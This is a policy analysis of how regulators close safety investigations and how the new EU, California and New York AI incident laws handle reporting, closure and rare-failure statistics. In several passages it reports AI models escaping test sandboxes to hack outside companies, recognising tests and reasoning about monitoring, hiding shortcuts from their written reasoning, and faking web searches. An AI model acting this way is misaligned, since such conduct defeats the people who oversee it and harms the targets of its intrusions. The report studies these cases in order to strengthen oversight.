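The FAA can reconsider a fault whenever new failures come in, and anyone can petition it to issue or change an airworthiness directive, because directives are regulations. The National Academies found no documented independent review of the FAA's risk decisions, so reopening depends largely on new failures or outside objections.

FDA staff usually drop a signal without formally closing it, so there is no closure to reverse. New reports or a journal article can lead the agency to reconsider the signal. Anyone can also file a citizen petition asking the agency to act, but they have to know about the problem first.

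### What monitoring could look like

A regulator can monitor closed cases with little effort if it sets a threshold for another review when it closes them. Suppose a fault has been producing two reports a quarter, and the regulator decides to look again if a quarter brings six or more. If the true rate stayed the same, reports would reach that threshold in 1.7 percent of quarters, or about once in 15 years. If the rate tripled, they would reach it within two quarters 80 percent of the time.

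A computer could run this check on every closed case. With 268 cases like this one, the regulator would get four or five false alarms a quarter, and a screener could probably dismiss most of them in a day or two. The trigger would need adjusting as the number of products in use changed, and news coverage could set it off. The check would also be too slow for a fault that might kill someone the next time it appeared.

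NHTSA told the auditors in 2015 that it was developing controls to make its panel revisit an issue or open an investigation when certain criteria were met. It did not say what the criteria would be.

### The argument for closing cases early

The main reason for closing weak cases quickly is still the shortage of investigators. In 2014 NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints, and the auditors counted 20 people in its investigation divisions.

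False alarms can also be very expensive. NHTSA had sought a recall of nearly 50 million airbag inflators made by ARC Automotive, of which seven, or about one in seven million, had ruptured on US roads. After the industry questioned whether all the inflators were defective, the agency backed away in December 2024 and chose to investigate further (Transport Topics' *NHTSA Retreats From Massive ARC Air Bag Recall*). At an illustrative $100 per replacement, the recall would have cost about $5 billion. A ruptured inflator can kill, so the low count did not rule out a recall, but the potential cost was a good reason to demand better evidence.

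Defenders of early closure can also point to staff cuts. *U.S. auto safety agency that's probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff* (Laing, 2025) reported the first layoffs in February 2025. By summer, the agency expected to shrink from 772 employees to 555, according to Reuters figures in Ford Authority (2025). NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* lists the equivalent of 782 full-time staff in fiscal 2025, 590 in 2026 and a request for 544 in 2027. These totals cover the whole agency, so the defects office may have lost more or less than a quarter of its staff. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had cut no safety-critical employees (Claims Journal, 2025).

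Other safety agencies are short of staff too. Behm (2026), testifying for the inspector general, told a House subcommittee that the FAA had too few inspectors to easily complete all required inspections. The NTSB's staff fell from 445 in fiscal 2024 to 416 in September 2025, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*.

The number of investigations NHTSA opens does not follow staffing closely, however. Between 2016 and 2021, the divisions that the auditors studied grew from 54 people to 88, but NHTSA opened about as many cases a year as before. In 2025, with far fewer employees, it opened 28 investigations between mid-March and November, up from 21 in the same months of 2024 (Sidley's *Open for Business*). Staff cuts could still make investigations slower or shallower without reducing the number opened.

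Some delays the auditors found had little to do with headcount. Staff said that managers took extra time to word petition denials tactfully. In one case, managers accepted a manufacturer's request for more time in April 2021 but did not tell the investigator, who did not draft the paperwork until October.

NHTSA staff make their hurried decisions before a formal investigation opens, when they set aside complaints and decline proposals. The audits do not suggest that the agency rushes the formal investigations themselves, most of which run far past their targets. A staff shortage justifies making the early decisions quickly, but it is a poor excuse for leaving out the reasons, because a few sentences would have been enough to explain each of the 18 unexplained refusals in 2013.

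A preference for cases that will succeed is harder to defend. About 70 percent of the investigations in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls, and one manager feared that opening too many fruitless cases would hurt the office's credibility with manufacturers. NHTSA declined 32 of the 56 proposals from 2013. Suppose it had investigated the other 24 and 70 percent had led to recalls, or about 17. If only a fifth of the declined proposals concerned real defects, investigating all 32 as well would have added about six recalls. The office would have found more defects, but its success rate would have fallen from 70 to 41 percent.

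NHTSA's remaining defense is that it gets many recalls without a formal case, because manufacturers often act after informal talks. Manufacturers may well move faster when they can avoid a public investigation. But if Honigman is right that the agency has little part in most recalls, the talks may prompt few of them. Better records of the talks would show how many recalls they prompted. The auditors also found a case in which informal handling delayed a recall. NHTSA gave a manufacturer time to repair more cars under a service bulletin, without telling owners about the problem, and later had to open an investigation.

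## Laws and bodies for investigating AI incidents

NHTSA can settle some matters informally because manufacturers know that it can demand their records and seek a recall. Few regulators have such powers over AI systems outside vehicles, aircraft and medical devices. Who investigates an AI incident depends on where the harm happens, the size of the model and the severity of the damage. The laws on AI incidents are new, and some of their main provisions have not yet taken effect.

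In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that EU law required a report in this case but may not require one for future incidents. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that California's AI safety law did not cover the hack.

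### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in elevators. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
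- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices products on sale) in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the system's user learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure.

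The provider then investigates its own system, assesses the risk and takes corrective action. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. Article 73 has no rule on when an authority may close its inquiry, what evidence it needs or whether it must publish reasons.

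Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but it covers little so far. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept that date but postponed the sections that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this postponement the most consequential of the changes. The sections now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Until the relevant date, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. Most systems already on sale by those dates will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly.

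The Act also required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, with a reporting template (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance*), but the Commission does not appear to have published one. Many terms in the definition of a serious incident remain vague, as DLA Piper warned.

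### The largest general models

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, sets limits of two to 15 days depending on the harm.

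The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These could bring in reports that a developer would not make itself.

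In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened recently, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If they are, a developer could report fewer incidents because it notices fewer of them.

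The Act lets the Commission end a dispute over a model's systemic risk by making the developer's commitments binding and declaring that there are "no further grounds for action". The Act has no general rule for closing an inquiry into a model when the developer makes no commitments.

### How the AI Office closes a case

The same amending law made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. ChatGPT is in the first group because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its model. For systems in either group, the AI Office can inspect offices, copy records, question staff and order companies to give it access to the system. It can also order companies to preserve their data, and fine companies that supply misleading information.

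Of the laws examined here, only this one has a rule for closing a case without a remedy. If the AI Office finds no grounds for a decision of non-compliance, it must close the proceeding by a formal decision and publish that decision, including the company's name and the main content. EU product law also requires regulators to state the exact grounds for their decisions, so the company should receive reasons, and the public should be able to read at least their main points.

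The AI Office decides whether to close a proceeding based on whether the company has broken the EU AI Act. The rule does not include the number of incidents, their severity or their cause. If a system complied with every requirement but still hurt people at a rate that nobody had measured, the Office would have to close the proceeding.

The duty to publish also applies only to formal proceedings. The AI Office can request information and inspect offices before it opens one, and if it drops the matter at that stage, it need not publish anything. The public can't see NHTSA's early decisions either. If the AI Office declines a national authority's request to act, it must give that authority its reasons within four months, but it does not have to make them public.

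A company can also end a case by offering commitments, which the AI Office makes binding. The Office may reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information from the company. The last ground would have applied to the first Autopilot case, in which Tesla gave NHTSA incomplete mileage data. The law lists no grounds for reopening a case that the Office closed because it found no breach, though the Office could presumably start a new investigation.

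### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four events:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, that results in death or injury;
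- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion of damage would not meet any of the first three definitions, and would meet the fourth only if the model had also deceived its developer. This probably explains why the law did not cover the Hugging Face hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake, according to Pho. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

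Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A report includes the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

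The Office must review these reports, but the law does not describe the review or let the Office demand logs, inspect a company or order a fix. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer must report incidents but faces no penalty under this law for not reporting them.

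The law does not mention closing an inquiry. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office must produce an annual summary without names. Legislators might learn from the summary that the Office had reviewed four incidents, but not which companies were involved or why the Office took no further action.

California attorney general Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On November 16 he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). Bonta accused OpenAI of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*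 (2026)). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but it may end in a settlement that leaves the cause unexplained.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that bring it closer to California's law. She signed those changes in March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The amended act defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's law and requires the same four items in an incident report (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

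New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of the time California allows, which is the biggest difference between the two states' reporting rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will share enforcement with the attorney general (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*). The RAISE Act does not appear to set out how an inquiry ends. But the department has broad power to make rules, so even without a new law it could probably require the office to publish its reasons for closing an inquiry.

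| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, largest models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
| In force | Since August 2026, but with little effect before December 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
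| Rule for closing an inquiry | Only for systems the AI Office supervises | Only when the developer makes commitments | None | Apparently none |

### Federal agencies and Congress

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report incidents. California and New York can each let developers follow an equivalent federal standard, if one is created, instead of the state's own. The closest federal requirement is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which covers only vehicles.

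The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents from AI companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, as part of an industry study. But the FTC has no duty to investigate each serious incident.

That same month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and collect data on how likely they are to cause "adverse AI incidents", such as a loss of control. Congress has not passed it. The bill focuses on testing systems before release, which would not settle who investigates after an incident.

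### Nobody has to report use

None of these laws requires developers to state in an incident report how much people use the system. Under the AI Act, the Commission can consider the number of registered users when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk, but that number does not show how often they use the model, and it does not go into incident reports.

The lack of exposure figures would hamper an inquiry into the Hugging Face hack. Suppose the models had escaped in one of 100 similar tests run by OpenAI. The 95 percent upper bound on the chance of an escape would be about 1 in 21 per test. With one escape in 100,000 tests, the bound would be about 1 in 21,000. A regulator might reasonably suspend testing in the first case and accept better containment as enough in the second. The Commission reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic for the number of incidents but not the number of tests.

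Regulators could obtain these figures without new laws. The EU's AI Office can ask for them in an information request. In California, large developers already send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state could ask them to include the number of tests and hours of use. In the EU, high-risk systems will also need a plan for monitoring them after sale, and exposure data would fit well in that plan. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a standard plan, and the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

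### What the public databases count

Two public collections of AI incidents are compiled without legal powers. Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Most submissions are news stories, and editors group those about the same event into one entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to find and classify incidents in news articles.

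The OECD monitor's entry on the Actually Smart Summon case, *US Regulator Closes Probe into Tesla's AI Summon Feature After Minor Collisions*, shows how hard the monitor's counts are to interpret. NHTSA counted 159 incidents, but the entry treats them as one "AI Incident". According to an AI-written explanation, closing the investigation does not negate the harm. This classification is fair, but an analyst who added up entries would give 159 failures the same weight as a single wrongful arrest.

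The totals also depend on what journalists cover. Suppose a database gains 100 entries one year and 200 the next, while use of AI grows fourfold. If the press covers the same share of incidents in both years, the rate per use has halved. But if it covers 10 percent of incidents in the first year and 2.5 percent in the second, incidents have risen from 1,000 to 8,000 and the rate per use has doubled.

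The databases are still useful for finding similar cases. An investigator who sees one chatbot give dangerous medical advice can search for others that did the same. But a lack of entries about a system is very weak evidence that it is safe, because most harm from a chatbot happens in private conversations that no journalist sees.

### A chatbot inquiry that ended without a penalty

Regulators have already closed AI inquiries under older laws. One inquiry concerned My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology that Snap added to its messaging app, Snapchat, in 2023. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued a preliminary enforcement notice that October. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the privacy risks to users before launch, especially to children aged 13 to 17.

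The ICO closed the case in May 2024, saying that Snap had reviewed the risks more thoroughly and that the new assessment complied with data protection law. It also said that Snap had shown it had appropriate safeguards in place, and that the ICO would keep monitoring the chatbot. The ICO published its decision, so outsiders can see which legal test it applied.

The decision settles whether Snap's paperwork was good enough, but it is weak evidence of how often the chatbot harmed anyone. Snap said in June 2023 that more than 150 million people had sent over 10 billion messages to My AI. If one message in a million had led to a harmful reply, there would have been more than 10,000 such replies. A regulator could have estimated the actual rate by checking a random sample of conversations, with suitable privacy protection, although the ICO did not need to do this to answer its legal question.

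In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about My AI to the US Department of Justice, saying its investigation had found reason to believe the chatbot posed risks and harms to young users. It did not publish the complaint. The referral does not necessarily conflict with the other regulator's decision to close its investigation, since the two applied different laws, but it shows that one regulator's closure is weak evidence that a product is safe.

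### What investigators would need to see

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, are harder to investigate from public reports. In their 2025 paper *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups: the system itself (such as its training data), its surroundings (such as hidden instructions on a web page), and errors of understanding (such as misreading a request).

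If an agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the cause could be poor training, an instruction hidden in the invoice or a misunderstanding of the user's budget. Each cause needs a different fix, but the payment record looks the same in each case. Ezell and his coauthors therefore want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and to give them to investigators on request.

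Existing law only partly requires companies to keep and share the records needed to investigate an AI incident. The AI Office can order a company to keep data, but only once it knows of a reason to ask. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but that duty has been postponed. The short incident report that California requires need not include logs.

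*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries. It identifies seven design choices, including whether reporting is mandatory, whether near misses count, and what happens after a report. The new laws cover mandatory reporting in detail but contain much less about what happens afterward. They also leave out most near misses. If a model escapes a test and does no damage, the EU's definition would not require a report, and in most cases neither would California's, even though the escape may be the best warning a regulator could get.

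### Proposals for an accident board

Some researchers want an independent body to investigate AI accidents, similar to the NTSB. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, with powers to review plans, monitor systems and analyze failures. The main attraction of such a board is its independence, because under Article 73 the provider investigates first, much as Boeing assessed the MD-11 bearings itself. A board could also publish the cause of an accident even when nobody had broken a law.

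After the Hugging Face hack, the Commission and California's attorney general both began asking questions, but they are mainly looking for violations of the law. The evaluation group METR published an account of the incident, but it cannot compel evidence from anyone. None of the three has to publish a finding on the cause.

The need for secrecy is a more serious problem. A detailed account of how a model escaped could help attackers. California's legislature exempted incident reports from disclosure partly because publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A board could redact such details or publish them later, but outsiders would then be less able to check its conclusions.

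Companies may also share less with a board if its findings could be used against them in court. US law deals with this in aviation by barring NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. A similar rule for AI would probably make developers more open, but people harmed by a system would lose a useful source of evidence.

Speed is another difficulty. The NTSB had not published its final report on the MD-11 crash eight months after the accident, and an AI developer may replace a model in less time than that. Aviation investigators deal with this by publishing early findings, as the NTSB did on the MD-11 in January 2026, two months after the crash. A late report can still be useful, because newer models may share a fault with the one that failed.

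According to Uuk, Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and civil society groups and researchers have urged EU leaders in an open letter to support it. If the board resembles the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, it would help governments share information but would not investigate accidents itself. In the letter, they also ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers tell it, because the AI Act's most demanding obligations rely on developers' own declarations.

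## Closure rules for AI incident investigations

The new AI laws set deadlines for reporting an incident but mostly don't specify when a regulator may stop investigating it. Regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices have made enough mistakes in closing cases to suggest some rules. Researchers have proposed a few of these rules for AI, mainly on keeping logs and on outside review. The others are inferences from cases such as the first Autopilot investigation and the MD-11 bearing, and they are untested on AI systems.

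### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose an AI agent handles bookings and payments, and one user reports that it sent their savings to a stranger. The company tests the agent on 10,000 tasks, finds no serious failure and asks the regulator to close the case.

If an agent completes 10,000 tests without a serious failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. If people give the agent a million tasks a day, that result is compatible with up to 300 serious failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests, and that would still allow up to one serious failure a day.

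The largest AI services are much bigger. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each of these users gives the agent one task a week.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed at a million tasks a day | Failures allowed at 1.2 billion tasks a week |
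|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day | 360,000 a week |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day | 1,200 a week |
| 3.6 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 every three years | 1 a week |

Real use can supply evidence that would be impractical to gather by testing. At a million tasks a day, the agent completes 3 million tasks in three days, while RAND's hypothetical fleet of driverless cars would have needed more than a decade to drive enough miles. But a lack of reported failures counts as evidence only if someone would have noticed failures and future use resembles past use.

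### Limits set before the count

NHTSA closed the Summon case because incidents were rare, but it never said what rate would have been too high. An AI regulator could publish the highest rate it will accept for each level of harm before it has a case to decide, as the FAA does for aircraft. The figures below are illustrative.

| Harm from one failure | Highest acceptable rate per task | Clean tasks needed |
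|---|---|---|
| A mistake the user can undo | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A large financial loss | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| Death or serious injury | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Under these limits, 10,000 tests without a failure would be enough to close a case about mistakes that users can undo, but not one about lost savings. At a million tasks a day, the agent would need more than eight years of use without a failure to show that it meets the limit for deaths, so a regulator would have to use other evidence to close a case about deaths.

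The regulator should compare the upper bound, not the observed rate, with the limit. The agent's observed failure rate in the tests is zero, which would pass any limit, including one set for deaths. This rule is an inference from general reasoning about small samples and from the National Academies' criticism of the FAA's practice of comparing a single risk figure with its limit.

A limit on total harm can also miss a risk that falls on a few people, which is why the FAA has a separate limit on individual risk. Suppose a chatbot with a billion users sometimes gives the wrong dose for a rare drug. Only 500 users take the drug, each asks about it four times a month, and one answer in 2,000 is dangerously wrong. That makes about 12 dangerous answers a year, which would be easy to overlook among a billion users. But each of the 500 has a 2.4 percent chance of getting a dangerous answer in a year.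 To apply an individual limit to AI, the company would have to find out who is most exposed, and it may not know which users take the drug. It could estimate how many do from a random sample of conversations.

### Records that only the company holds

No AI law examined here requires a company reporting an incident to say how much people use its system. The Summon and Autopilot cases suggest that a regulator should require this figure, for the same period and versions as the incidents. The regulator should also choose the unit of use, because if an agent's typical task grows from 10 steps to 100, its failure rate per task could rise tenfold while its rate per step stays the same.

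Researchers have proposed that companies keep the records needed to find a cause, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that governments could require them to keep and share these records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which proposes methods for reconstructing AI incidents, adds that investigators need to identify the system's state at the time of the incident. Because the company may have replaced the model since then, it would probably need to keep a copy that investigators can run.

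Most of these records contain private conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that labs usually cannot share such conversations with outside researchers, so often only the company that built a model has the best evidence about it. Outsiders may not know that an incident happened. *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* (Schoon, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September an incident from May 2026, after an investigation by The Wall Street Journal.

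A company has good privacy reasons not to publish conversations, but it can still count the failures in them. A regulator could specify how to identify a failure, have the company run that procedure on its own logs, and collect only the totals. The regulator's staff could check a random sample on the company's premises.

### How AI differs from a fleet of cars

Cars of one model share a design but differ in their parts, drivers and roads, whereas millions of people can use the same AI model at once, and one flaw can affect them all. If a popular website adds hidden text that tricks AI agents into sending money, every user whose agent visits the site is at risk within the same hour. An average of 300 failures a day could therefore mean 99 days with none and 30,000 on the hundredth, so a regulator who looked at a month without failures would learn very little about the risk.

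The same dependence weakens test results. If the company's 10,000 tests consist of 200 scenarios run 50 times each, and the agent handles a scenario the same way every time, investigators have only 200 independent observations. The upper bound is then 1.5 percent, 50 times the company's figure.

Models also change much faster than cars. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers studied four successive versions of the model behind ChatGPT, in use between August 2025 and March 2026. For a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more while one version was in use than from one version to the next. The researchers caution that changes to the model's standing instructions, among other adjustments, may account for part of this. An unchanged version number therefore does not guarantee that the product stayed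 the same.

Some users also try to make a model fail, which few drivers do. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 1,000 attempts. An ordinary user who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal, but someone who asks 3,000 times has a 95 percent chance of getting the answer. The failure rate per use therefore depends on how many people are trying, and it can jump after a news story explains how to do it. The reasoning in *Wheels* about expected misuse seems right for a product that people are known to attack, though a company might argue that such failures are the users' fault.

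Finally, a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. When Williams and colleagues asked a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real conversations, it labeled as tests 99 to 100 percent of standard test transcripts and 5 percent of real conversations. Recognizing a test does not prove that a model behaves better in one, but the model also reasoned about how it was being monitored or graded in 0.8 to 76 percent of test transcripts, depending on the test, and in 0.12 percent of real ones. A clean record in tests that the model can recognize is therefore weaker evidence than the same record in ordinary use.

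### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

Running 3 million tests is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from much smaller samples.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by a team at Anthropic, measures each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single response to it shows a harmful behavior. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 would look safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000.

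The highest elicitation probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the sample grows. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method fits a straight line between log n and −log(−log p) for the ten highest-scoring test queries, then extends the line to larger n. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01 percent, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.1 percent. The natural logarithm of p is then −9.2 and −6.9, so it moves a quarter of the way to zero with each tenfold increase in n. Repeating that step for larger n gives the forecasts in the last three rows.

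| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 percent | Tests |
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | Tests |
| 10,000 | 0.6 percent | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 percent | Forecast |
| 1 million | 5 percent | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their settings, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some missed by far more, which raised the average error to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. It was more accurate when forecasting how often queries would exceed a set danger level, with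 an average error of a factor of six or seven.

With errors of this size, a regulator can rely on a forecast that falls far below the limit, but not on one close to the limit. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in use and kept the kind of query the same. Going from 10,000 tests to 1.2 billion tasks is a 120,000-fold increase, and real attackers would change their queries.

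Williams and colleagues used a different approach, which they call deployment simulation. They took real conversations, with identifying details removed, between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model to see whether the simulation's forecasts were right.

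Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, against 54 percent for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. But assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well overall, because many rates hardly changed. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a behavior in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between their simulation and the live product, which they think they can fix.

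The method will usually miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Most of the study covered ChatGPT conversations and excluded business customers. Testing agents also requires simulating their tools. In one experiment with coding agents, a model asked to tell the real transcript from the simulated one was wrong 49.5 percent of the time, which is close to guessing.

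Outside investigators could use a version of this method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for OpenAI's private data. The WildChat forecasts identified the safer of two models only 64 percent of the time, so a regulator could use them to find where to look but not to decide whether to close a case.

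A third method, called RareTrap, needs as few as 200 queries and no access to the model's internals. It starts with random prompts and keeps those that produce the worst responses, say the worst tenth. It then generates variations on those prompts that produce responses at least as bad, keeps the worst tenth again, and repeats. If 30 percent of the responses cross the danger line after three rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

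Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used RareTrap to estimate the probability of very long or repetitive responses in 12 models. Such responses waste computing power but seldom hurt anyone. They warn that the probabilities apply to their artificial prompts, not to how often the behavior happens in real use. A regulator could still use RareTrap to compare a model before and after a fix. The method finds a failure by building on milder versions of it, so it would probably miss one that appears without them.

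### Evidence that a fix worked

Nearly every recalled Tesla received the Autopilot update, but NHTSA doubted that the update worked. The share of products updated is even less useful for AI, since a company can update every user's model at once. The Autopilot, Zoox and Waymo cases suggest that a regulator should instead ask for failure rates on comparable tasks before and after the change, along with results from new tests.

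Suppose the agent sent money to the wrong person 3 times per million payments before the update. Treating that rate as exact, a million payments without an error would show that the rate had fallen, and 10 million without an error would show that it had fallen by at least 90 percent. At 100,000 payments a day, reaching those totals would take 10 and 100 days. The company might well replace the model within 100 days, so investigators would also need to count a more common event, such as wrong payments that users stopped at the confirmation screen.

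A fix can also make failures harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

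An investigator who counted only the shortcuts the model openly discussed in its reasoning would have overstated the improvement. The share of shortcuts discussed openly fell from about 89 percent to 64 percent, so the investigator would have to multiply the count by 1.13 before the change and by 1.57 after it to get the true total. Investigators would not know these multipliers unless they had another way to find the hidden shortcuts.

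A fall in reports is good evidence of a fix only if the company can show that it is as likely to notice a failure as before. Investigators can check this by looking at what the model did, such as the files it changed or the payments it sent, as well as at its reasoning. They could also plant known failures in the logs and see how many the company's monitoring finds. If it catches 60 of 100, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tasks with no detected failures is about 5/n instead of 3/n.

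### Published reasons and outside review

The EU's AI Act requires a provider to investigate a serious incident but, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), does not specifically require it to report the result. The regulator could then close a case without anyone outside the company having seen the evidence. NHTSA's closing resumes are a better model, although the one for Autopilot left out the totals that would have revealed its mistake.

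For an AI case, a closing document could give the number of incidents, the amount of use, the versions covered, the upper bound and the limit it had to meet, the suspected cause, and the evidence for any fix. Cases that the regulator drops before opening a formal investigation should also get a closing document, because NHTSA makes most of its decisions at that stage. These suggestions are inferences from the vehicle cases.

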